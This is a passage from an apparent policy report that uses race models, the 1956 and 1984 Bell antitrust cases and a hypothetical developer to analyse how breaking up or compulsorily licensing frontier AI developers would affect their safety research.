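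Adding teams usually raises the risk, but one exception matters for breakups. If teams know only their own capability, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut precautions in this case, and the winner is less likely to be a weak team when there are five. Armstrong and his co-authors still conclude that merging teams usually helps. Dividing them would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could forget each other's capabilities. The staff of a laboratory that a court had just split could hardly do that.

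Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a different set-up and also finds that more competitors race harder. In it, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all three, but each counts only its own share of the danger when it decides how fast to go. They finish in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule that served their joint interest. Gan also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources towards speed.

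Gan holds safety effort fixed at 5% of computing power, so the model can't forecast how a safety budget would change, but it does give an idea of what a bigger one might achieve. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. The fall is limited partly because the model assumes diminishing returns, so that five times the computing yields only about 1.6 times the safety knowledge. The 75% is also an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

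### Replies to the race model

The conclusions depend on how much a developer gains by being first. Askell and her colleagues point out that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and buyers have made failure expensive for them. Racing to be first is dangerous mainly in industries where failure hasn't been made expensive.

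Other researchers qualify the result on information. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or more dangerously if they find they are close. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. An order requiring developers to disclose their progress could therefore increase or reduce safety.

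Buyers may also pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the harm. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains over its fee, adds its own safety training and competes for customers. A safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for it, and the developer profits from safety even though it bears none of the harm.

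The developer doesn't collect the whole saving, so it may still invest too little. It invests more when it has more bargaining power, so a remedy that gave its customers more bargaining power could reduce its safety training. Competition among the agencies leads each to spend more on safety to outdo the others, but it also lowers their profits, which gives them less reason to invest. The main model has only one developer, so it doesn't cover competition between developers. Tsoy also limits it to everyday errors, excluding catastrophes.

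That restriction helps reconcile the two theories. Customers notice wrong answers and may pay to avoid them. They are less likely to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people, and a race discourages this kind of precaution. More competition could therefore change the kind of safety research firms do, even if the amount stayed the same.

The race model also covers only the precautions a team takes with its own system, not research that other teams can use, such as a published interpretability method. So it is a better guide to whether a firm will delay a release for more testing than to whether the firm will keep an interpretability group.

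### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international expert review, warned that competition could lead AI developers to underinvest in safety. It based this warning on economic theory and studies of other industries, and reported that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the risk that a firm will lose customers to less careful rivals if it delays a model for more testing. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence that these work in the long run.

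*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) suggests that falling behind competitors leads to less safe development. If real developers behave the same way, an order that set one firm back could harm its safety work more than an order that slowed every firm equally. An idealised race is very different from the situation of a company with lawyers, customers and a safety team, so the experiment is a reason to watch for this effect but can't be used to estimate its size.

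The staff counts in the previous section don't show how competition affects safety research either. Technical safety staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while competition between developers became much more intense. Competition evidently didn't stop the growth, but nobody knows how fast the field would have grown without it.

On 29 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to encourage some safety effort but not to slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster.

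### A decision rule for one project

A forecaster can bring these arguments together in a rule for a single safety project. A firm funds the project if

m × k × B + e ≥ c

Here B is the harm the project would avoid if the whole industry used the results, and m is the firm's market share, which stands in for its share of that harm. The firm bears only part of the harm from its own products, through lost sales, repairs, fines and damages, and k is that part. Finally, e is the firm's gain over rivals, and c is the project's cost. All amounts are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

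Take a project that costs 30 and would avoid harm of 100, for firms that bear 80% of the harm from their own products:

| Who decides | m × k × B | e | Total | Funded at a cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with 60% of the market | 48 | 0 | 48 | Yes |
| One of three firms with 20% each | 16 | 0 | 16 | No |
| The three firms together | 48 | 0 | 48 | Yes |
| One of the three, if safety wins customers | 16 | 20 | 36 | Yes |
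| The same firm, after an order to share its results | 16 | 5 | 21 | No |

The large firm would pay for this project even without any gain over rivals, as long as its share was at least 37.5%. If a court splits the firm into three equal parts, none of them will pay for the project alone unless doing so brings a gain over rivals of at least 14, even though the project would still avoid 100 of harm at a cost of 30.

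The three could also pool their money. Each would pay 10 and avoid 16 of its own losses. But a firm that drops out and uses the results anyway, which economists call free-riding, avoids the same 16 without paying. The project is still just worthwhile for the remaining two, who would pay 30 and avoid 32 between them. If a second firm drops out, the last would have to pay 30 to avoid 16, so the project ends. A pool needs some way to keep its members, such as the joint ownership that bound the regional telephone companies to Bellcore. Felstead suggests that AI developers could share computing power for safety work, though fear of antitrust law may put them off.

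In the last two rows of the table, a small firm funds the project because safety gives it an edge worth 20, but stops when an order to share the results cuts the edge to 5. Gan's model appears to imply the opposite because it deals with findings about capability. Laboratories that publish all of these at once slow down to the safer common pace, since sharing removes the reward for speed. Sharing safety findings removes the reward for safety, so the effect of an order depends heavily on which kind of findings it covers.

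A race raises the cost, c. If rivals draw level and the delay to a release costs the large firm another 20, c rises from 30 to 50 and even that firm drops the project. The law changes k, the share of the harm from its own products that a firm has to pay for, but this affects small firms less than one might expect. If each of the three firms had to pay for all of that harm, its benefit would rise only from 16 to 20. For a catastrophe, k could be far below 0.8, because a bankrupt firm stops paying. Even with c at 30, the large firm would drop the project once k fell below 0.5.

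An economist with access to a developer's records could estimate most of these terms. A finding of liability gives a market share, but harm depends on how people use a model, so a firm with 20% of sales might account for 40% of the dangerous uses. Past incidents and insurance claims help estimate k. The best sources for e are contracts in which customers asked for particular safety tests, and bids that the firm lost because it lacked them. The economist can estimate the cost, including delay, from usage logs and release schedules. Checking what happened to each safety team after an earlier fall in revenue would also show how much its funding depended on sales.

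### Costs and benefits outside the rule

A project can pass the test and still go unfunded because the firm lacks cash. Anthropic must pay for its minimum computing purchases from Amazon and Google before it can fund optional research. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a study by Kang of American cartels, groups of firms that illegally fixed prices. The firms innovated more while the cartels were running, which Kang attributes to higher profits making research easier to finance. A remedy that cuts a developer's profits could therefore make safety research harder to finance, even if m, k and e stayed the same.

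Convictions can outweigh all the other terms. If the founders of a firm with 20% of the market treated the whole harm of 100 as their own loss, they would fund the project after any breakup, as long as they had the money and voting control. Investors who cared only about profit would count a benefit of 16 and cancel it.

The rule also applies to one firm at a time, so it doesn't account for duplicated work. If safety gave each of the three small firms an edge of 20, all three would fund the project, spending a total of 90 on results that one could have produced for 30. The extra spending can still be worthwhile if the firms try different methods. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as 87.5%. If they all try the same method, the extra 60 raises the chance of success much less.

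The Bell breakup provides some evidence that a larger number of firms will try a wider range of methods. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that the range of telecommunications inventions widened by about 8.9% compared with similar technologies. The paper measured this range by counting the narrow patent categories inventors were active in, which indicates how many approaches people tried but not how many worked.

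## Compulsory licensing: the 1956 Bell decree and what a licence would mean for AI

In 1956 AT&T had to license its whole patent collection to outsiders, yet Bell Labs kept growing for at least another decade. This seems to contradict the decision rule in the previous section, which predicts that a firm will do less research if it has to share the results with its rivals. But a frontier AI developer under a similar order would lack several of the advantages that protected research at Bell.

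### What the decree ordered

The government sued in January 1949 to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric, and divide Western Electric into three competing firms. It accused Bell of closing the telephone equipment market to rivals, partly through exclusive supply contracts and partly by refusing to license patents. The settlement seven years later contained no breakup, as Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) recount in their working paper *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, had lobbied to keep the company whole. The Attorney General had invited AT&T to suggest concessions "with no real injury", and in 1954 AT&T offered compulsory licensing. Investors apparently considered the terms lenient, since AT&T's shares gained about 11% relative to those of other large companies as the terms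 took shape early that year.

The 1956 decree entitled anyone who applied to a free, non-exclusive licence on any Bell patent issued before 24 January 1956, for any kind of equipment. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with Bell, got free licences only if they gave Bell free licences in return. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents.

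For later patents, Bell could charge a reasonable royalty. If Bell and an applicant couldn't agree on a royalty within 90 days, either side could ask the court to set one, and Bell had to show that the royalty it had proposed was reasonable. Bell could also demand licences in return, at reasonable royalties, on the applicant's patents for communications equipment. Bell couldn't avoid these duties by selling a patent, because the buyer had to take them on.

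A patent rarely contains everything a manufacturer needs to know, so the decree also gave American licensees a right to Western Electric's manufacturing drawings and specifications, but only for equipment it made for the Bell companies. Bell could charge for copying and for a fair share of the development cost, and could require licensees to keep the material confidential and use it only for licensed manufacture. Foreign-controlled firms had no right to the material, and any government department could restrict its release for national security reasons.

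The other main term limited what Bell could sell. AT&T could offer only regulated communications services, and Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that the Bell companies used. The decree made exceptions for government work and a few unusual products, such as the artificial larynx. AT&T also agreed to sell Westrex, a subsidiary that specialised in sound equipment for films and had $16 million of sales in 1955, according to the trade magazine *Broadcasting Telecasting*.

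Within 25 years, that limit was unclear. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated interstate telephone service, told AT&T to offer terminals and computer-based services through a separate subsidiary, without the traditional published tariffs. The Justice Department believed this would violate the decree. AT&T risked punishment whether or not it obeyed the commission, so it asked the federal court in New Jersey for a ruling in *United States v. Western Electric Co.* (1981). The opinion also mentions a recent applicant who wanted the court to set royalties on Bell's modem patents, so the licensing duty was still in use.

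### Who built on Bell's patents

An inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it even if the licence is free, so citations show how much others used Bell's technology before and after the decree. Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 Bell patents, all published before the suit began, with 70,180 non-Bell patents that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations.

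From 1949 to 1954 the average control patent received 0.183 citations a year from other companies. From 1955 to 1960 it received 0.119, since patents attract fewer citations as they age. The average Bell patent received 0.179 in the first period and 0.135 in the second. If Bell citations had fallen by the same amount as the control group's, the second figure would have been 0.115. The estimated effect of the decree is therefore 0.020 citations a year per patent, an increase of 17%. Across all 7,820 Bell patents, that is about 940 extra citations in six years, or one for every eight patents. The paper's estimate of the value of the additional inventions is up to $5.7 billion, on the generous assumption that none of them would have existed without the decree.

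The 17% comes from the working paper. The journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) has the same title and reports a lasting rise in innovation outside telecommunications, but its abstract gives no percentage. A summary by the American Economic Association, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), dates the start of the rise to 1956 instead of 1955 and gives a higher top valuation of $5.8 billion. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, repeated the published design without the transistor patents. Their estimate also works out at about 17% of the control group's average.

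But *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, apparently an earlier draft of the same study, put the rise in citations at only 7%. Its 17% figure is for the growth of all patenting in the affected fields, which the 2017 paper puts at 25%. For citations, 17% is the best single estimate, but a different choice of patents and controls can lower it to 7%.

The decree gave little that was new to General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and International Telephone and Telegraph, four large companies that already had patent agreements with Bell. They accounted for 12% of all citations to Bell's patents, but their citations did not increase. This suggests that the increase among other companies did not happen simply because Bell's technology became more fashionable in 1955.

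Newcomers did most of the extra inventing. Young and small inventors, meaning those with fewer than ten patents before 1949 and a first patent less than ten years old, increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Unlike large firms, which could trade their own patents for Bell's, newcomers had nothing to offer in exchange. Former Bell employees and their co-inventors cited Bell's patents less after the decree, so the rise didn't come from departing staff taking their knowledge with them.

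### Why telephone equipment saw no gain

About 42% of the patents were most likely to be used in telephone and telegraph equipment, the market the government had sued over. Almost none of the extra citations came from that field. A rival could now copy a Bell telephone without paying royalties but had almost nobody to sell it to. The Bell operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which made over 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment, and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

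The government had expected this. In May 1954 Stanley Barnes, who later signed the decree on its behalf, called a policy of licensing at reasonable rates "only good window dressing", because Western Electric was already too far ahead. A House subcommittee that investigated the settlement concluded in 1959 that it had left the equipment monopoly in place.

The other 58% of the patents, many of them from Bell's wartime work and basic research, covered things Bell didn't sell. Customers in those markets were free to buy from anyone, and the decree kept Bell out. The decree therefore failed as an antitrust measure, but it helped inventors in industries unrelated to the case.

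The evidence on total patenting is less clear. Watzinger and colleagues found about 25% more patenting from 1955 to 1960 in narrow technology groups that contained a Bell patent than in similar groups that didn't. But the gap had begun to widen in 1953, before the decree. They note that the transistor became available for licensing around then, though the increase remains when they leave out computer patents. Some of the fields with Bell patents may have been growing faster anyway.

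### The transistor licences

Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 and began to license it on standard terms in 1952, while the government's suit was still pending. Historians generally attribute the open terms to fear of the court, since high prices would have drawn attention to Bell's market power. Some Bell engineers also wanted to license it because they hoped other companies would make improvements that would benefit Bell.

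A licensee paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. The royalty was 5% of the price of each transistor, falling to 2% in 1953. Bell also taught more than 100 representatives of almost 40 companies how to make transistors at a nine-day symposium in April 1952, and published the material in books that became known as "Ma Bell's cookbook".

Nagler and colleagues matched 72 transistor patents with similar patents owned by others. Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% after 1952, eight times the increase for Bell's other patents after the decree. About 44% of the extra citations came from a different field of technology, compared with a sixth for the other patents. When the decree reduced the royalty on existing patents to zero in 1956, citations didn't rise further. Inventors seem to have cared much more about access on known terms than about a fee of a few per cent.

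It's harder to say how much the teaching contributed. Companies that attended a symposium increased their citations about sixfold relative to the control average, but they were probably the most interested to begin with. Citations from companies that didn't attend doubled, and there were so many more of these companies that they accounted for two-thirds of the total increase. Some of them had presumably learned from the books.

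The 135% estimate is less certain than the 17% estimate because no other patent of the time was much like the transistor. In the 2017 paper, which used a broader set of transistor patents, the rise was 52%. Nagler and colleagues also compared how often different industries cited the same patents, which requires no matching, and again found a large increase outside telecommunications. They can't tell whether licensing led to more inventions or brought forward ones that somebody would have made anyway.

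### What happened to research at Bell

Bell itself built less on its older inventions. On the working paper's estimates, it cited each of its existing patents 0.006 fewer times a year than expected, a drop of about a third from the expected rate of 0.019. Outsiders' citations more than offset this drop, and total citations, including Bell's own, rose by about 13%, although the statistical evidence for that total is weaker.

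The wider research programme held up better. Watzinger and colleagues estimated how many patents Bell would have filed if it had kept its share of each field, and its actual output was only slightly lower. AT&T's accounts show research spending steady at 0.5% of revenue from 1949 to 1960, though they may leave out Bell Labs itself. The laboratory's headcount shows a slowdown:

| Year | Bell System revenue | Bell Labs staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue |
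|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $3.2 billion | 6,000 | 1,875 |
| 1955 | $5.3 billion | 10,000 | 1,887 |
| 1960 | $7.3 billion | 12,000 | 1,644 |
| 1965 | $11 billion | 15,000 | 1,364 |

Staff numbers rose by 67% in the five years before the decree and by 20% in the five years after it. Military work during the Korean War may have enlarged the laboratory before the decree. The revenue figures aren't adjusted for inflation, which accounts for part of the fall in the last column. The table neither shows that the decree slowed hiring nor supports the claim that licensing had no effect.

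The kind of research Bell did changed more clearly. Before the decree, Bell could enter other industries, so a discovery in almost any science might have led to a product. After 1956 it could profit only from communications, and the share of its patents in that field rose. The decree's ban on other business probably caused this shift, since compulsory licensing alone would have given Bell no particular reason to favour communications.

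Bell also had unusually little to lose from licensing. As a regulated monopoly, it didn't rely on patents to pay for its research. The free licences covered only inventions it had already made, and its royalties on new ones were close to what it had charged before. Most of the new users worked in markets that Bell couldn't enter. Watzinger and colleagues cite a model by Acemoglu and Akcigit in which compulsory licensing lets laggards catch up, which makes everyone compete harder, but also shortens the time a leader can profit from an invention. Outside telecommunications, Bell had no lead to protect, so only the first effect applied.

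A compulsory licence would affect a frontier developer in both ways, because its most capable licensees would be rivals selling to the same customers. The Bell case is therefore better evidence that outsiders will use technology a court orders a company to license than that the company will keep developing such technology.

### Evidence from other licensing orders

The United States confiscated 4,706 German-owned American patents during the First World War and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms, which paid royalties, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare fields with and without these licences. Invention by Americans rose by 20% more in the licensed fields. That is close to the Bell estimate, though it measures new patents instead of citations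 to old ones.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser then studied the effect in Germany, and found that invention there was 28% higher in fields where Americans had licensed German patents. These tended to be fields with poorer prospects, so the true effect may have been larger. *When Breaking Patent Rights Is Good for Innovation*, a Smith School of Business summary of what seems to be the same research, reports an increase of 38%, and of 25% for high-quality patents. It adds that firms whose patents the Americans had licensed later patented substantially more in those fields. Moser attributes the increase to new competition, which she says pushed established firms to invent.

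These results show that a firm can respond to licensing by doing more research. But the seizure affected only American patents, so the German firms kept their protection at home and could reasonably regard the seizure as a one-off wartime measure. An AI developer under a court order covering its main market and future work would have less reason for optimism.

In 1977, the economist F. M. Scherer compared research spending, as a share of sales, at American firms under licensing decrees with spending at similar firms without them, and found no sign that the decrees had reduced it. This is more direct evidence than patent counts. But courts tended to impose such decrees on technological leaders, which spend heavily on research anyway, so a firm could have cut its research after a decree and still have spent more than the firms it was compared with.

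None of these studies supports the prediction that a licence will make research collapse. But they mostly concern established manufacturers with patents, and an AI developer's safety research is a different kind of property.

### What an AI licence could cover

Bell's patents were easy to license because each had a number, a date and a published description, and the decree obliged Western Electric to supply a list on request. Nobody keeps a similar list of AI safety methods. Most of the useful knowledge is in code, data, trained models and what employees know. A decree copied from 1956 and limited to patents would miss nearly all of it, so a decree for AI would have to name other assets.

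| What the order covers | Who could use it | Effect on the owner's incentive | Existing and future work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents on safety methods | Anyone able to build the method | Small, because few methods have patents | Either is cheap to license |
| Published methods | Anyone, already | None for existing papers | A duty on future papers could lead the firm to publish less |
| Tools (code and trained components) | Groups with a model that the tool works on | Larger if the tools help win customers | Existing tools are safer to free than future ones |
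| Evaluation sets | Testers, governments and rivals | Moderate, since good tests are expensive to write | Old sets lose value, so users need new ones |
| Model weights | Groups with enough computing power and security | Severe for a current model, slight for a retired one | A duty on future models would threaten the main business |

A patent licence would mostly be a promise not to sue. It could reassure a start-up that wanted to build on a developer's method, but it would not give the start-up any code. The start-up would not need a licence to use a published method unless a patent covered it.

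Tools are the most promising thing for a licensing order to cover. But outside safety researchers might have no frontier model to use them on, much as Bell's rivals in telephone equipment had the patents but no customers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders already have this limit, since outsiders can use them on open models but not on Claude.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the earlier baseline, has 12 unreleased safety tools. Four of them work on models that anyone can download, and the other eight need the internals of a frontier model. A court orders Alder to license all 12, and 30 organisations apply. Five are rival developers, and the other 25 are universities, nonprofits and start-ups. All 30 get licences to all 12 tools, but the 25 can use only four of them. Only the five rivals can adapt the other eight, because only they have frontier models of their own.

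That result may still be acceptable, because the rivals run the other models most in need of checking, and one good monitoring method in use at six developers may prevent more harm than 25 extra papers. But the benefit to safety and the damage to Alder's incentive would come from the same licensees. To help the other 25, the order would also have to give them some access to Alder's model.

Judging by the transistor symposia, the licence should also include teaching. If ten of Alder's 120 core safety staff each spent a month a year training licensees, this would take less than 1% of the team's time. The books that came out of the symposia may have reached more inventors than the events did, so written guides and worked examples should come first.

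Evaluation sets, the questions and tasks that developers use to test models, stop working if a developer trains on them, because a model can then pass without being any safer. Patents don't have this weakness. An order that gave Alder's tests to every rival could make the tests useless within months. Independent testers could instead hold the questions and run them on each developer's models, or Alder could license most of the set and keep some back to detect cheating. Tests for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, can also be hazardous in themselves and need tighter handling.

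Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, inspect and change the model. A licence on weights would therefore solve the access problem for the 25 outside groups. But if licensees could sell the same model, its price would fall towards the cost of running it, and the income that pays for Alder's research would fall too. A research-only licence would reduce that income much less, and one limited to a retired model would hardly reduce Alder's sales. Researchers would learn less about the problems of new models from a retired one, but they could still test their methods on it.

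An order could also bar a developer from certain businesses, as the 1956 decree barred Bell. If Alder couldn't sell safety-testing software, firms that licensed its tools wouldn't have to compete with it. Bell's licensees did best where they didn't compete with Bell. But Alder would have no reason to develop testing tools beyond its own needs. Bell's shift towards communications suggests that Alder would shift its research towards the products it could still sell. The restriction would also go out of date quickly, because a new model can do what a separate product did a year earlier.

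### Existing tools and future tools

The cost of a finished tool is already spent, so freeing it can't undo the research. The danger is that the firm expects the court to do the same to the next one. The earlier example of a firm with 20% of the market shows how strong that expectation has to be. Its project cost 30, avoided harm worth 16 to the firm, and gave it an edge over rivals worth 20, or 5 if it had to share the results. Let q be the firm's estimate of the chance that it will have to share. It funds the project if

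16 + (1 − q) × 20 + q × 5 ≥ 30

which holds as long as q is no more than 0.4. An order that covers only existing tools could still end the project if it persuades the firm that a second order is more likely than not.

Royalties could make up the shortfall. If the firm knows it must share but can charge, it needs 9 in royalties to bring its return up to the project's cost of 30. Split among 30 licensees, that is 0.3 each, or 1% of what it would cost any of them to repeat the project. The transistor record suggests that a modest price would deter few commercial users. A university might be unable to pay even that, but if the royalty were a share of sales, as Bell's was, a group with nothing to sell would owe nothing.

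The 1956 terms therefore suit safety tools fairly well, since existing work would be free and later work available at a reasonable royalty. Other decrees of the period set different terms. The 1953 judgment in *United States v. General Electric Co.*, the lamp case, gave existing patents on lamps and lamp parts to the public but required only licensing for those on lamp-making machinery. Another decree, against a maker of tabulating machines, limited the duty to share technical information to five years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A time limit makes sense for AI tools, which may be useless after five years, and it gives the firm a date after which it can keep new work to itself.

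Any cut-off between existing and future work gives the firm an incentive to move work across it. Bell did this with its patents. Those issued before the decree would be free and later ones would earn royalties, so Bell stood to gain by delaying its own applications. From the first half of 1955, patents that Bell had applied for in 1953 became less likely to issue than comparable ones from other companies. Applications from 1949 had shown no such delay. Bell managed this even though its applications went through a public patent office. An AI developer could postpone finishing a tool without anyone outside noticing, so the cut-off should depend on when staff first used the tool, as recorded in the company's code history, and should fall before settlement talks begin.

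Secrecy would be the harder response to detect. An inventor has to publish an invention to get a patent, and Bell kept applying for patents because they still earned royalties. A safety team that must license whatever it publishes or names as a tool could continue its research but stop writing it up. Headcount and spending could then seem normal while fewer results reached other researchers. Alder's list of completed safety projects, with publication dates, would reveal this sooner than headcount would.

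### Weights and security

The main objection to the widest form of licence is that forcing a developer to hand over a frontier model's weights could help criminals or hostile states. When customers use a model through the developer's service, the developer can watch for misuse, block an account or fix a fault. It can't do this for a copy that someone else runs. Anyone with the weights can train the model further to remove its refusals, and a court cannot recall the weights once people have copied them.

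Licensing to a few trusted organisations reduces the danger but creates more places from which the weights could be stolen. Suppose each holder independently has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in any year. If the developer and ten licensees hold them, the yearly chance of at least one theft rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. The 2% is invented, and a university laboratory would probably be easier to steal from than a company with a large security team, so the real increase could be greater.

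Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence needn't mean publication. The 1956 decree excluded foreign-controlled firms from Bell's technical information, allowed confidentiality terms and let government departments impose restrictions. A modern order could add security standards, inspections and a research-only rule. Those conditions would deter careless or dishonest licensees but would be less effective against a skilled thief. Leaked weights are also easier to exploit than leaked factory drawings, because the thief doesn't have to build a factory.

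A second reply is that people can already download capable models, so only the risk added by a further release should count. This is a good argument for licensing older or less capable models. It weakens as the model becomes more capable, and antitrust cases tend to involve the firms with the best models.

Security arguments can also serve a defendant's commercial interests. The Defense Department helped save Bell from a breakup in 1956, and Bell's equipment monopoly lasted for decades more. A court should therefore ask which asset creates the danger and whether a narrower order would avoid it. It may well be true that nobody else can safely hold the weights of Alder's best model, but that would not justify withholding an interpretability tool that works on public models.

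For most safety research, outsiders could work on the developer's own computers, where they can read activations and run experiments without taking a copy of the weights. Compared with licensing the weights, this would let the developer keep more of its income and leave a thief with one target instead of eleven. But researchers would depend on the developer, which could delay or limit their access or watch what its critics are testing. A licence on weights makes the most sense for a retired model, or where a developer has repeatedly obstructed research on its own computers.

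## What the 1984 breakup did to invention and research at Bell

The 1956 decree left the local telephone networks and their equipment supplier under one owner, and rivals still couldn't reach customers without that owner's cooperation. The 1984 breakup ended that dependence, and other companies then invented more. Bell Labs and its offshoots kept up their research staff for well over a decade, but their work gradually moved towards things their owners could sell soon. The breakup therefore looks like a success in patent data, but many former Bell researchers describe a loss.

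### The case and the settlement

In its 1974 complaint, the Justice Department objected that Bell refused to connect rival carriers and rival telephones to its local networks, and also that the local companies bought most of their equipment from Western Electric. The trial began in 1981. The Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration wanted a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, promised to litigate "to the eyeballs", as Watzinger and Schnitzer recount.

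On 8 January 1982, AT&T agreed to a consent decree under which it gave up its local companies. Those companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not make equipment. In return, AT&T could enter the computer business, which the 1956 decree had barred it from. That freedom may have been one of its reasons for settling. Any estimate of the breakup's effect therefore covers both the separation and the end of the old restriction. A frontier developer would get no similar benefit, because no decree now keeps it out of a market.

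The local companies soon began buying more of their equipment from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% by 1986. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

The lawsuit itself may have done some damage. Irwin Dorros told a seminar in April 1984 that the court proceedings had set progress back by about five years, according to the notes in the MIT Research Program on Communications Policy's *Research at Bell* (1984). Dorros was an executive at Bellcore, the regional companies' new research organisation. But the industry's patents show no such loss, since American patenting in telecommunications kept pace with patenting in similar fields from 1974 to 1980.

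### Who paid for Bell Labs

Before the breakup, telephone customers paid for research through their bills. The local companies and Long Lines sent AT&T a share of their revenue under what Bell called licence contracts, and part of that money went to Bell Labs. Arno Penzias, the laboratory's vice-president for research, said that AT&T received 2.5% of all telephone bills to fund central services, including research. State regulators usually accepted the charge. In a February 1985 study of the breakup's likely effects, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, said that regulators occasionally disallowed part of the charge because they saw no benefit to local customers.

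Bolter, McConnaughey and colleagues put the local companies' payments for research and systems engineering at $464.5 million in 1982. This was about 0.7% of the Bell System's sales, but more than twice what Bell Labs spent on scientific research, which took about a tenth of its $2 billion budget. Most of the laboratory's other work was product development. Western Electric paid for the design of its own products, and in 1979 it supplied 60% of the laboratory's funding.

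IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T* (2005) describes the research charge as a "pittance" that only a regulated monopoly could have added to its prices. Regulation may even have encouraged the spending. Robert Calderbank of AT&T Labs pointed out, in a comment printed with Noll (2003) in *Workshop on Basic Research in Telecommunication*, that Bell earned a guaranteed return on its investment, so it earned more by investing more.

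The separation ended the local companies' payments for research. AT&T replaced them with a formula, the "composite allocator", which charged each remaining business for research according to its size, staff and revenue. The long-distance business paid about half, and the equipment and computer businesses paid the rest. Federal regulators had to approve the formula because they didn't want telephone customers to subsidise AT&T's computer business.

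Under this system no single business controlled the research budget, which gave scientists some protection. But AT&T now had to compete for the revenue that the formula divided up, and it had competed badly before. Its share of American office switchboard sales had fallen from 100% to 24% in eight years. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that research would depend on yearly decisions by management, and that the uncertainty alone could harm long projects.

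### Invention across the industry

To estimate how much people would have invented without the breakup, Watzinger and Schnitzer used the Patent Office's classification, which divides each subclass of technology into groups. They counted a group as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it from 1965 to 1974. They compared these 232 groups with 6,144 other groups in the same 75 subclasses. In the subclass for transmitting digital information, for example, they counted error correction as telecommunications and used Morse code equipment for comparison.

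Patenting trends in the two sets of groups were similar from 1970 to 1982, then diverged. The main results cover patents filed from 1982, when AT&T and the government announced the breakup, to 1990. The intervals show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| American telecommunications patents | +19.0% | 7.0% to 31.1% |
| The same, without Bell's patents | +20.8% | 7.7% to 34.0% |
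| The same, with Bell but without software and data patents | +16.1% | 2.4% to 29.8% |
| Variety of inventions, including Bell's | +7.0% | 1.2% to 12.8% |
| Other telecommunications firms' research spending, as a share of sales | +1.6 percentage points | 0.2 to 2.9 points |
| Patents by Bell's successors | −107 a year (−24%) | −148 to −67 a year |
| Highly cited patents by Bell's successors | +15.8 a year (+37%) | 12.7 to 18.9 a year |

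The 19% rise amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents by American inventors. The 8.9% increase in variety excludes Bell's own patents. Watzinger and Schnitzer also checked whether new patents shared less wording with earlier ones. Their estimate suggests that they did, but its confidence interval includes the possibility of no change.

Most of the new inventions came from companies with experience in the technology. Firms with patents from before 1981 accounted for 63% of the increase, and firms already active in the same subclass for 51%. Including foreign inventors doubles the number of extra patents, and Japanese inventors account for 41% of that larger total. The 19% figure excludes foreign inventors because some of their patents probably covered products that foreign firms had already developed for their home markets.

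Companies might simply have patented more of what they were already inventing, and data on research spending help test this. Among 78 companies outside the Bell family, telecommunications firms increased research spending as a share of sales more than other electronics and communications firms did. Their research spending also seems to have risen by about $56 million per company, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no increase.

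At about the same time, federal regulators lifted price controls on sales of telephone equipment and some data services, and began to license mobile telephone networks. Leaving out software and data patents lowers the estimate only to 16%. Mobile telephony is harder to rule out as a cause, since it would have encouraged invention in telecommunications even if Bell had not been broken up. But the result doesn't depend on any one class of technology, so a single new product is unlikely to explain all of it.

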